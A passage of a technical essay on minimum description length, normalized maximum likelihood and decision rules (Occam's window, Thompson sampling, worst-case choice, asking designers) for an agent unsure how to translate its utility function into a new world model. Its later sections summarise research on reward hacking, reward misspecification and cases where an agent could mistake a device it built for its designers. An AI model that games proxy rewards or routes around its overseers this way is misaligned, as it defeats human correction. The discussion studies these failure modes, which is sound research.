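where each maximum is over bridges and the sum runs over every data set y that could have occurred. The logarithm of S is the parametric complexity of the set of bridges. Here it is log₂ 1.7, or 0.77 bits, which is also NML's regret on both reports.

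The mathematician Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that no distribution has a smaller worst-case regret than NML. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a distribution Q never has a regret of more than R bits. Then Q(x) is at least 2^−R times the best-fitting probability of x, for every x. Summing over all data sets gives 1 ≥ 2^−R · S, so R is at least log₂ S, which is NML's worst-case regret.

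Normalized maximum likelihood minimizes worst-case regret, not worst-case code length. The difference matters because minimizing the longest possible message about a single report would mean giving "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each and ignoring both bridges.

Parametric complexity measures how many distinguishable bridges a set contains. For a finite set, Grünwald shows that S equals the number of bridges minus the sum of each bridge's probability of producing data that another bridge fits better. F produces a misleading "no" with probability 0.1 and G a misleading "yes" with probability 0.2, so S is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. With ten independent reports, the two bridges are hard to confuse and the complexity rises to 0.994 bits. The two-part code's regret is still 1 bit, so for a short list of clearly different bridges, refined MDL improves on it very little as reports accumulate.

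### Adding the prior back

The version of NML above treats all bridges alike, regardless of program length. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a more general version in which a luckiness function gives each hypothesis a weight. The resulting code does best on data that suit a heavily weighted hypothesis, so its user is lucky to get such data. If each bridge b has weight 2^−K(b), this version uses the same prior as the mixture.

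It is then easy to compare the three codes. The two-part code gives x the probability

T(x) = max 2^−K(b) · P(x | b).

The mixture replaces the maximum with a sum over all bridges. That sum includes the largest term, so the mixture never gives x a lower probability than T(x), and its code is never longer than the two-part code.

NML with this luckiness function gives x the probability T(x) divided by the sum of T over all data sets. That sum can't exceed the mixture's total, which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Dividing T(x) by the sum therefore can't make it smaller, so the NML code is never longer than the two-part code either.

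Neither the mixture nor NML always gives the shorter code. If we rescale the prior weights to sum to 1, both are probability distributions over the same data sets, so one can give a higher probability to some data set only if it gives a lower probability to another. In the example, the mixture has the shorter code for "yes" and NML for "no".

NML saves the same number of bits over the two-part code on every data set, 0.23 in the example. The mixture's saving varies with the data. It equals −log₂ P(b₀ | D), where b₀ is the shortest bridge, so it is larger when the committing agent ignores more probability. The mixture saves 0.34 bits in the corridor, where the shortest bridge has a posterior probability of 64/81, and 2.3 bits where that probability is only 1/5.

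*Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) shows that, given the same luckiness function, NML minimizes the worst case of a regret that takes the weights into account, while the mixture minimizes an average version of that regret. A family of predictors lies between these two one-part codes.

Grünwald and Roos distinguish luckiness from belief. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a large prior considers it likely, whereas someone who gives it a large luckiness may only hope that it will be useful while data are scarce. If the designers used luckiness, they wouldn't have to argue that short bridges are probably right. But an agent that wants to maximize expected utility needs probabilities, and hoping that short bridges will compress the data well doesn't provide them.

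### What the agent can do with a better code

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) is a distribution over data, so it doesn't supply the distribution over bridges that the mixture policy needs. Refined MDL can pick a single hypothesis by maximizing the product of luckiness and likelihood. With 2^−K as the luckiness function, this picks the shortest bridge. The normalizing sum is the same for every bridge, so it can't change which one is picked, and an agent that commits to one bridge will act exactly as it would without NML.

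With a constant luckiness function, the rule picks the best-fitting bridge regardless of program length. In the corridor, A and B would then tie.

NML's guarantee doesn't protect the agent's goal, because the definition of regret contains no utilities. If the designers had valued diamonds a million times as highly, or had wanted none at all, NML would be the same. (Choosing actions by their worst case in utility is a different rule.)

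For prediction-equivalent bridges, a more efficient code can remove information the agent needs. Suppose one bridge translates carbon-14 as type 6, another translates it as type 6b, and the two have equal weight. They assign the same probability to all data, so their parametric complexity is zero. The bit that names one of them doesn't help encode the data, so both the mixture and NML omit it. But that bit was the only part of the message that recorded whether carbon-14 counts as diamond.

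### Weights below zero

For a single report, we can recover credences from NML by writing it as a mixture. NML's forecast of 0.53 for "yes" matches that of a mixture with weight 8/17 on F and 9/17 on G.

Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, prove that NML can often be written exactly as a weighted sum of the hypotheses, if the weights may be negative. Suppose a summary of the data, such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, contains everything relevant to the choice of hypothesis and can take M values. If M of the hypotheses give linearly independent distributions over those values, some weighted sum of those M hypotheses equals NML exactly.

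Their smallest example has one observation with three possible outcomes and three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Weight in NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −2/3 |
| p₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| p₃ | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 7/3 |

The best-fitting probability is 1/2 for every outcome, so NML gives each outcome 1/3. Only the weights in the last column produce these probabilities. The only positive weight belongs to p₃, even though p₃ is not the best fit for any outcome.

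These weights would make a mixture agent behave absurdly. Suppose the three hypotheses are bridges, and a new state is worth 1 under p₁ and 0 under the other two. Its average utility would be −2/3, so the agent would give up some utility to avoid a state to which no bridge assigns negative utility. A state worth 1 under p₃ and 0 under the others would average 7/3, although no old state is worth more than 1. Barron and colleagues don't suggest using the weights this way. They use negative weights to calculate the probabilities of observable data, which are never negative.

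The representation of NML as a mixture also depends on how much data the agent expects. With two independent reports, the number of "yes" reports can be 0, 1 or 2, but F and G are the only bridges, so no pair of weights, positive or negative, gives NML. Even when positive weights exist, as they do for a single report, they describe how to code a data set of a given size, so they shouldn't change an agent's opinion of what carbon-14 is worth.

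### Choosing between families of bridges

Refined MDL helps more when the choice is between whole families of bridges. The 18-bit translation rule described earlier leaves ten rare isotopes undecided. The committing agent chooses a 20-bit rival instead, because each of the 1,024 bridges that complete the rule is longer than 20 bits.

If the evidence contains nothing about the rare isotopes, the 1,024 bridges all assign it the same probability, so the family's parametric complexity is zero. Its total is then 18 bits, which beats the 20-bit bridge. The mixture favors the family too. With refined MDL, then, the committing agent no longer overlooks a good rule because it comes in many versions. But refined MDL doesn't settle the ten details, so the agent still needs another way to value those isotopes.

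Normalized maximum likelihood would penalize the family for its flexibility if the data could test that flexibility. Suppose the evidence included one perfectly reliable report on each isotope. Then, for each possible pattern of ten reports, some bridge in the family would predict that pattern with certainty, so S would be 1,024 and the complexity would be 10 bits.

Families of bridges with adjustable numbers work similarly. Suppose one bridge sends a borderline state to "diamond" with probability 1/2, independently for each sample, while a family of bridges leaves that probability adjustable. The laboratory tests ten samples and reports "yes" eight times.

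| Code for the ten reports | Length |
|---|---|
| Probability fixed at 1/2 | 10.0 bits |
| Family, crude two-part code | 10.7 bits |
| Family, NML | 9.4 bits |

The crude code spends log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, to name one of the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. NML charges only 2.2 bits for the parametric complexity. An agent that used the crude code would therefore keep the fixed bridge and value a borderline diamond at half an ordinary one. With NML, it would choose the family, adopt the best-fitting probability and value the borderline diamond at 0.8. The lead is only about half a bit, however, and a mixture agent that started with equal weights on the two would settle on about 0.67. (This uses the standard prior within the family that is introduced below.)

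A two-part code can avoid waste by giving every data set exactly one codeword. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2018), by Boullé, Clérot and Hue, studies such a code, which first encodes the number of "yes" reports and then which arrangement with that number occurred. It takes 9.0 bits for the reports above, fewer than NML. If all ten reports had been "yes", it would have taken 3.5 bits, more than NML's 2.2.

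### Agreement with Bayes

For a family with k adjustable parameters and n observations, the parametric complexity is approximately

(k/2) · log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. The first term adds half a bit per parameter each time the amount of data doubles. The second term depends on the family's form. Fechner's and Stevens's laws of perception both have two parameters, but Grünwald notes that Stevens's law can fit more patterns and so fits more random noise.

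(For coin tosses, the formula gives ½ log₂ n + 0.33. Grünwald's tutorial has −2.67 instead of 0.33 because it uses the reciprocal of the Fisher information. With ten tosses that would make the complexity negative, which is impossible.)

The same formula connects NML to the mixture. Jeffreys' prior gives each value of θ a weight proportional to √|I(θ)|. For a large class of standard families, a mixture with this prior has almost the same code length as NML given enough data, as long as the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edges of their range. Even for the ten reports above, the mixture takes 9.3 bits and NML takes 9.4. For other families, a constant difference can remain if the data don't come from any member of the family. When there is a luckiness function, Grünwald and Roos multiply it by √|I(θ)| to get the matching prior.

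With enough data, an agent that mixes over bridges within each family will usually rank the families as refined MDL does, so the choice of code matters mainly when data are scarce.

If the list of families is infinite, the agent also has to count the bits that name a family. Grünwald shows why with an extreme case in which every family has one member. All the complexities are then zero, so an agent that didn't count those bits would pick whichever hypothesis fits best, however contrived. Counting them turns refined MDL back into the two-part code, so when each family is a single bridge, the agent again picks the shortest bridge.

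### When the complexity is infinite

NML doesn't exist if the sum S is infinite, which happens with some very ordinary families. Suppose the laboratory's scale has an unknown constant error, and each reading also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the average reading must lie in a range of width R, then with n readings

S = R√n / (σ√(2π)).

With a range of 10σ and 100 readings, the complexity is 5.3 bits. Each doubling of the range adds 1 bit, so the complexity is infinite if the range has no limit. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* finds the same problem in the Poisson and geometric families, two common models for counts.

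Designers could limit the range, but the right limit is rarely clear, and a later reading may fall outside it. They could also encode the range first, which brings back a two-part code. A third option is a luckiness function that favors some region. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) treats this function as the coder's subjective view of the truth. As a default, Grünwald and Roos recommend setting aside the first few observations and using their likelihood as the luckiness function, so that the data determine the region.

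None of these repairs is neutral, because each requires choosing a range, a weighting or the number of observations to set aside, much as measuring K requires choosing a language.

### Codes that an agent can compute

Even when S is finite, computing it may take far too long. The definition requires finding the best-fitting hypothesis for every data set that could have occurred, and 100 yes-or-no reports have 2^100 possible outcomes. Some families allow shortcuts, and Barron and colleagues developed their signed mixtures to provide them. For n coin tosses, these mixtures reduce the computation to a sum of n + 1 terms.

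An agent using NML must also know in advance how many reports it will get, because that number affects the probabilities. In the example with F and G, NML gives "yes" a probability of 0.529 if the agent expects one report. If it expects two, the probability that the *first* will be "yes" is 0.548, even with the same bridges.

Prequential codes avoid both problems. They predict each observation from the earlier ones and encode it with that prediction, so the total length is the sum of the observations' code lengths. The predictions need some smoothing, because after two "no" reports the best-fitting probability of "yes" is zero, and a "yes" would then take infinitely many bits. Adding half an imaginary "yes" and half an imaginary "no" to the counts fixes this, and for yes-or-no data it gives exactly the mixture with Jeffreys' prior.

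In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how much information a neural network has learned. They encode each piece of training data with the current network, then train the network on it. They add up the code lengths and subtract the code length of the same data under the final network. The difference, which is the area under the training loss curve above its final level, estimates the network's description length.

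The estimate isn't rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound. For a stricter figure, Finzi and colleagues use "requential" coding, in which a student network trains on data that a teacher network generates. The code length includes only the gap between the two networks' predictions at each step. Requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding. The prequential estimates are usually several times larger, but both methods rank datasets in much the same order.

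That may be good enough for ranking datasets, but weights on bridges need far more precision. Suppose two bridges are trained networks of about a million bits each. An error of 1 percent in one estimate is 10,000 bits, which changes the odds between them by a factor of 2^10,000. A mixture agent that used such estimates without allowing for their error would put practically all its weight on one network. It would then act like the committing agent, and which network it followed would depend on measurement error.

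## What rules lie between one bridge and the full mixture?

Better codes leave the agent with the same two policies, and both have serious faults. Committing ignores rivals that are nearly as probable as the shortest bridge, and the mixture can follow a bridge with almost no probability. Several rules avoid one fault or both. (Most of them come from work on uncertain rewards or uncertain world models, and applying them to bridges is our own step.)

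Suppose the diamond maximizer can make 10 stones of carbon-14, make 9 stones of ordinary carbon, or vaporize its carbon into a hot cloud. The shortest bridge counts carbon-14 as carbon, but a rival 2 bits longer doesn't. A third bridge, 10 bits longer than the shortest, agrees with the rival except that it translates the cloud as 20,000 diamonds.

| Action | Shortest (0.799) | Rival (0.200) | Cloud bridge (0.0008) | Average |
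|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 stones | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary stones | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Cloud | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 15.6 |

The committing agent makes carbon-14 stones and the mixture agent makes the cloud. Neither makes ordinary stones, although these are best or nearly best under both of the probable bridges. Other rules choose differently:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Average over bridges within 4.3 bits of the shortest | Ordinary stones |
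| Draw one bridge at random from the posterior | Carbon-14 stones 80% of the time, ordinary stones 20%, the cloud 0.08% |
| Choose the best worst case | Ordinary stones |
| Ask the designers | Carbon-14 stones if they say carbon-14 counts, otherwise ordinary stones |

### Averaging within a fixed gap

The first rule keeps every bridge whose total length is within g bits of the shortest. It picks the action that maximizes

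Σ P(b | D) · E(a, b),

where the sum runs only over the bridges it kept. With a gap below 2 bits, the agent makes carbon-14 stones. With a gap of at least 2 but less than 10 bits, it makes ordinary stones, and from 10 bits on it makes the cloud.

Statisticians call this Occam's window. According to *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014), Madigan and Raftery introduced it in 1994 and kept only models at least 1/20 as probable as the best one, a gap of at most 4.3 bits. Later versions allow wider gaps.

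The rule protects against single bridges with tiny probabilities and huge stakes, but a narrow gap can also remove most of the posterior, as with the 1,024 rivals that each trailed by 8 bits. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the rule lowers expected utility by at most the total probability of the bridges it drops. With N candidates, a gap of log₂ N + 10 bits keeps that total below 1/1,024. For the 1,024 rivals, that gap is about 20 bits. A gap that wide would let the cloud bridge back in, so a designer can't guard against both problems just by adjusting g.

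Statisticians may want to exclude the many models that fit poorly. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) recommends the window partly because these models can together keep a large share of the posterior and make the results hard to interpret until there is an enormous amount of data. With bridges, however, a large group may together represent one good rule with a few details left open.

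That paper's version has a second step, which drops any model that contains a simpler and more probable one. This step would be a mistake for bridges. The rule "six protons and six neutrons" adds a condition to "six protons", so the agent would drop the longer rule whenever the simpler one was even slightly more probable, and would lose its doubt about carbon-14.

An agent that drops a bridge also stops tracking how well it fits. The dynamic version of the window can "resurrect" dropped models, but it assumes that the relevant models at each moment are close to those from the moment before. If the right bridge is very different from the current favorites, the agent might never reconsider it.

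### Drawing a bridge at random

Under the second rule, often called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one bridge at random, with each bridge's chance equal to its posterior probability, and takes the best action under that bridge. This limits the cloud bridge's influence to one decision in 1,281, even if the stakes rise from 20,000 diamonds to 10^40.

A random draw is still worse than a good average over bridges. If we ignore the cloud bridge, it yields 8.2 diamonds on average, compared with 8 for always making carbon-14 stones and 9 for always making ordinary ones. It also rules out any compromise that isn't the best action under at least one bridge.

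An agent that draws again before every decision has a 63 percent chance of making the cloud at least once in 1,281 decisions, and it may keep converting its stock back and forth in the meantime. Drawing once and keeping the result avoids this, but then the agent can't learn.

Poland (2006), in *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning*, proves that forecasts from random draws converge to the truth, provided that the true hypothesis is on the list and the prior has finite entropy. Entropy, −Σ w ln w, measures how widely the weights are spread. As before, let w be the prior weight of the truth. The total error, measured as squared Hellinger distance, is at most a constant times

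Π · ln(1/w).

Here Π is what Poland calls the entropy potential, the largest entropy the weights could reach if evidence lowered the false hypotheses' weights by any amounts and left the true hypothesis's weight unchanged.

If the weights fall off quickly enough along the list, Π is of order ln(1/w). For a 20-bit truth, the limit for random draws is then about 190 times a constant, whereas the limit for the single most probable hypothesis is 22 million. For a list of 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, Poland's results give a limit of about 123 for random draws, 7 for the mixture and 21,504 for the most probable hypothesis. Picking a surviving bridge at random in the earlier example with a thousand cut-offs was a draw of this kind, and its total error was about 13.

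Random draws can fail even when the mixture's predictions are perfect. In a version of one of Poland's examples, each report is a fair coin toss, and the agent gives this hypothesis a prior probability of 99 percent. It spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over 2^1,000 other hypotheses, one for every possible sequence of 1,000 reports. Each report eliminates half of the surviving sequences and doubles the weight of the rest, which predicted it with certainty, so the sequences' total weight stays at 1 percent. The mixture gives each report a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent that draws at random picks one of the sequences in about 10 of the 1,000 rounds, and in those rounds it predicts the result of a fair coin toss with certainty.

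The guarantee doesn't cover the usual weights 2^−K over all programs. Their entropy is infinite because K is such an efficient code that its average diverges. Poland instead uses weights proportional to 2^−K/K², which give a finite limit. This has the same effect as lengthening a 20-bit bridge by about 9 bits and a 1,000-bit one by about 20. Even then, the agent would keep drawing prediction-equivalent bridges at the same odds forever.

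### The best worst case

The third rule takes a set B of plausible bridges and picks the action that maximizes

min E(a, b), with the minimum over b in B.

Carbon-14 stones and the cloud have a worst case of 0, and ordinary stones have a worst case of 9. Ranking by the worst case protects against any deviant bridge as long as the right one is also in B, because the worst case can't be higher than the value under the right bridge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the same protection for a group of learned reward models, where it's enough if one of them doesn't overestimate the true reward.

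The rule ignores how probable the bridges in B are. If the ordinary stones were worth 0.1 under every bridge, the agent would still make them and give up an 80 percent chance of 9.9 more diamonds. The rule also fails if B includes a bridge so strict that nothing counts as a diamond, because every action then has a worst case of 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

One could instead compare each action's regret under each bridge, which is how far it falls short of the best action under that bridge. The strict bridge then no longer affects the choice. But ordinary stones have a regret of 19,991 under the cloud bridge, while the cloud's regret is never more than 10, so minimizing the largest regret selects the cloud.

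*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a formula that connects the average to the worst case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers.) For bridges, the formula values an action at

−β · ln Σ P(b | D) · e^(−E(a, b)/β).

When β is very large, this is the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero, it becomes the worst case. With β = 10 diamonds, carbon-14 stones are worth 7.0, ordinary stones 9 and the cloud less than 0.01. Ordinary stones have the highest value for every β up to about 16,000, so the result here doesn't depend on a precise choice of β.

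But the formula limits only improbable gains, not improbable losses. Suppose that making ordinary stones destroyed 100 diamonds under the cloud bridge. The stones' average value would fall only from 9 to 8.9, but with β = 10 the formula would give them a value of −29, and the agent would make carbon-14 stones instead.

A common shortcut subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the average. This is exact when the posterior over values is normal, but here it isn't. The shortcut gives the cloud a value of about −15,600, although no bridge gives it a value below zero.

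Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested worst-case choice on uncertain rewards in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assumed that the true reward has a known correlation with a proxy reward on the states that a trusted policy visits, and trained an agent for the worst reward that fits this assumption. In five environments, the agent had better worst-case returns than one trained on the proxy alone with a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. Its average reward was also higher over a wide range of correlations.

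The correlation implies nothing about situations the trusted policy never reaches, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within situations the trusted policy does reach.

### A robot that has never seen lava

An older experiment shows how caution deals with states that the designers never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but forgets that there might be lava. In the simulation, the training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass.

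The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behavior on the training map. Since that map has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that doesn't. The robot samples possible true rewards from its posterior and plans the path with the best worst case across those samples.

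In the harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that took Alice's reward literally entered lava much more often than the cautious one. The task was harder for both when a classifier first had to label every cell as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

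The robot could apply the worst case in two ways, by finding the worst reward for a whole path or for each step separately. The step-by-step method was substantially more robust, probably because a small sample rarely contains one reward function that gives every kind of terrain a low reward. But it can be too pessimistic about bridges. Suppose a plan makes five stones that count as diamonds only under the shortest bridge and five that count only under the rival bridge. The plan yields five diamonds whichever of the two bridges is right, but the step-by-step method values it at zero.

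The robot also needed a reference point, since each possible reward function had its own arbitrary zero. Bridges mostly avoid this problem because they share the old utility function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to fixing this.

### Covering most of the posterior

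Worst-case choice needs a rule for which bridges are plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose one for world models. Their agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until they cover more than a fixed share β of the posterior (not the β above), and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. If it applied this rule to bridges with β = 0.95, the agent would keep the shortest bridge and the rival, and make ordinary stones. Unlike a cutoff at a fixed bit gap, this rule can't discard most of the posterior.

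The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. To estimate how well the mentor would do, it draws a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. The mentor decides if the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero.

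Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event in a broad class, there is a world model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event hasn't occurred, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it on its list and so avoids the event, even if nobody has ever described the event to it. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

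1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the true model's prior weight and c is the weight of the model with the event relative to the true one.

This can require extreme pessimism. If the true model takes 20 bits and the event adds 10, a 99 percent guarantee needs a β that leaves out only one part in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while first could raise w greatly. They don't offer a practical algorithm, and they cite Gaskett's earlier finding that a more extreme kind of pessimism did more harm than good.

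The same argument applies to bridges. For every state missing from the log, some bridge fits the log and translates that state as worthless. A pessimistic enough agent would therefore never make the cloud on its own initiative, but it would also avoid carbon-14 stones if the log didn't cover them.

However, the result about matching the mentor doesn't carry over to an agent with bridges. Cohen and Hutter's agent observes its rewards, so models that are wrong about reward eventually lose their weight. An agent with bridges observes no utilities, so a bridge that makes the right predictions can stay on its list forever, even if it assigns utilities that are too low.

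### Asking the designers

Under the last rule, the agent asks whenever no single action is best under every plausible bridge. Carbon-14 stones are the best choice under the shortest bridge and ordinary ones under the rival, so the agent asks whether carbon-14 counts. It then gets 10 or 9 diamonds, depending on the answer. If we ignore the cloud bridge, the earlier calculation of an answer's value implies that the agent should be willing to give up as many as 0.8 diamonds to ask.

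Arbital recommends this over optimizing a probabilistic mix of all the matches, especially if different probable models call for different strategies. The agent needs to ask only about disagreements that affect its plans, which keeps the number of questions down even if bridges disagree about countless states. Ten yes-or-no answers would also be enough to identify the right one of the 1,024 versions of the rule with ten rare isotopes.

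But the agent has to find its designers in the new model. If the old model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the new one contains only quantum fields, then "programmer" needs a bridge as much as "diamond" does. Arbital suggests looking for whatever caused the agent's code. Another option is to define the designers by the messages that arrive on a certain channel, but then anything that sends the right messages would count as a designer, including a device the agent built.

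A commenter on the article replies that the agent could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics, through whatever process it first used to learn this. That seems right to me for an agent that learned the concept from experience. But such an agent could probably relearn "diamond" the same way, so the reply mostly applies to agents that had less need of a bridge to begin with.

Even if the agent finds the right people, it may not know when to ask. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study groups of AI judges that score answers. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own. With J judges,

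variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

If ten judges have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, their disagreement is only 0.09, but the error of their average has variance 1.01. If Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 1, their disagreement is ten times as high, but the error variance of their average is about a tenth as large.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because adding the error to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Bridges can share errors too. If the old laboratory mislabeled all heavy samples, every bridge that fits its log closely will contain the mistake. The bridges will then agree, so an agent that asks only when they disagree won't ask about those samples. Some randomly chosen questions might catch the mistake. Afrin and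 Shihab cite an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing questions by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

### Probability that belongs to no bridge

The weights 2^−K usually add up to less than 1, because a program produced by tossing coins may never finish or may output something that isn't a bridge, and because the weights count only the shortest program for each bridge. So far we have divided the weights by their total, which shares out the missing probability among the bridges in proportion to their weights. We could also treat the missing probability as the chance that the right bridge isn't on the list.

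Universal agents such as AIXI have a similar gap, because some of their hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. Others have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest it could equally well represent total ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as its hypotheses do. It values a policy with a Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility over those distributions.

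The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Whenever it goes for the 2, there is a 50 percent chance that the interaction ends. Always taking 1 is worth 1. Always going for 2 is worth 2/3 if the end counts as death. If the end means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, the worst it can expect is a reward of 1 at every later step, so going for 2 is worth 4/3.

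For bridges, suppose that the log doesn't favor any candidate, so that only program length matters, and that a missing bridge would have to agree that ordinary diamonds are diamonds. Under the ignorance reading, an action is worth

Σ 2^−K(b) · E(a, b) + m · (the action's worst case),

where m is the missing probability. This is a blend of the mixture and the worst-case rule. Let the three bridges have programs of 1, 3 and 11 bits, which keeps the gaps at 2 and 10 bits. The weights sum to 0.63, so m is 0.37. Carbon-14 stones are then worth 5, ordinary stones 9 and the cloud 9.8, so the agent makes the cloud.

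Changing the language so that every program begins with a useless extra 0 halves all the weights and raises m to 0.69. Ordinary stones are still worth 9, but the cloud drops to 4.9, so the agent makes ordinary stones, even though nothing about bridges or diamonds has changed. The extra bit doesn't change the choice of an agent that divides by the total. It also doesn't change the choice of an agent that assigns a single fixed value to the missing bridge, as the death reading would, because that adds the same amount to the value of every action.

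Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't automatically justify pessimism, and that a well-founded way of normalizing might be better. For bridges, there is little reason to think that m measures the chance that the right bridge is missing from the list. A list of three bridges with the codewords 0, 10 and 11 has no probability left over, but the right bridge may still be missing from it. Designers who want the agent to allow for that would have to set some probability aside on purpose.
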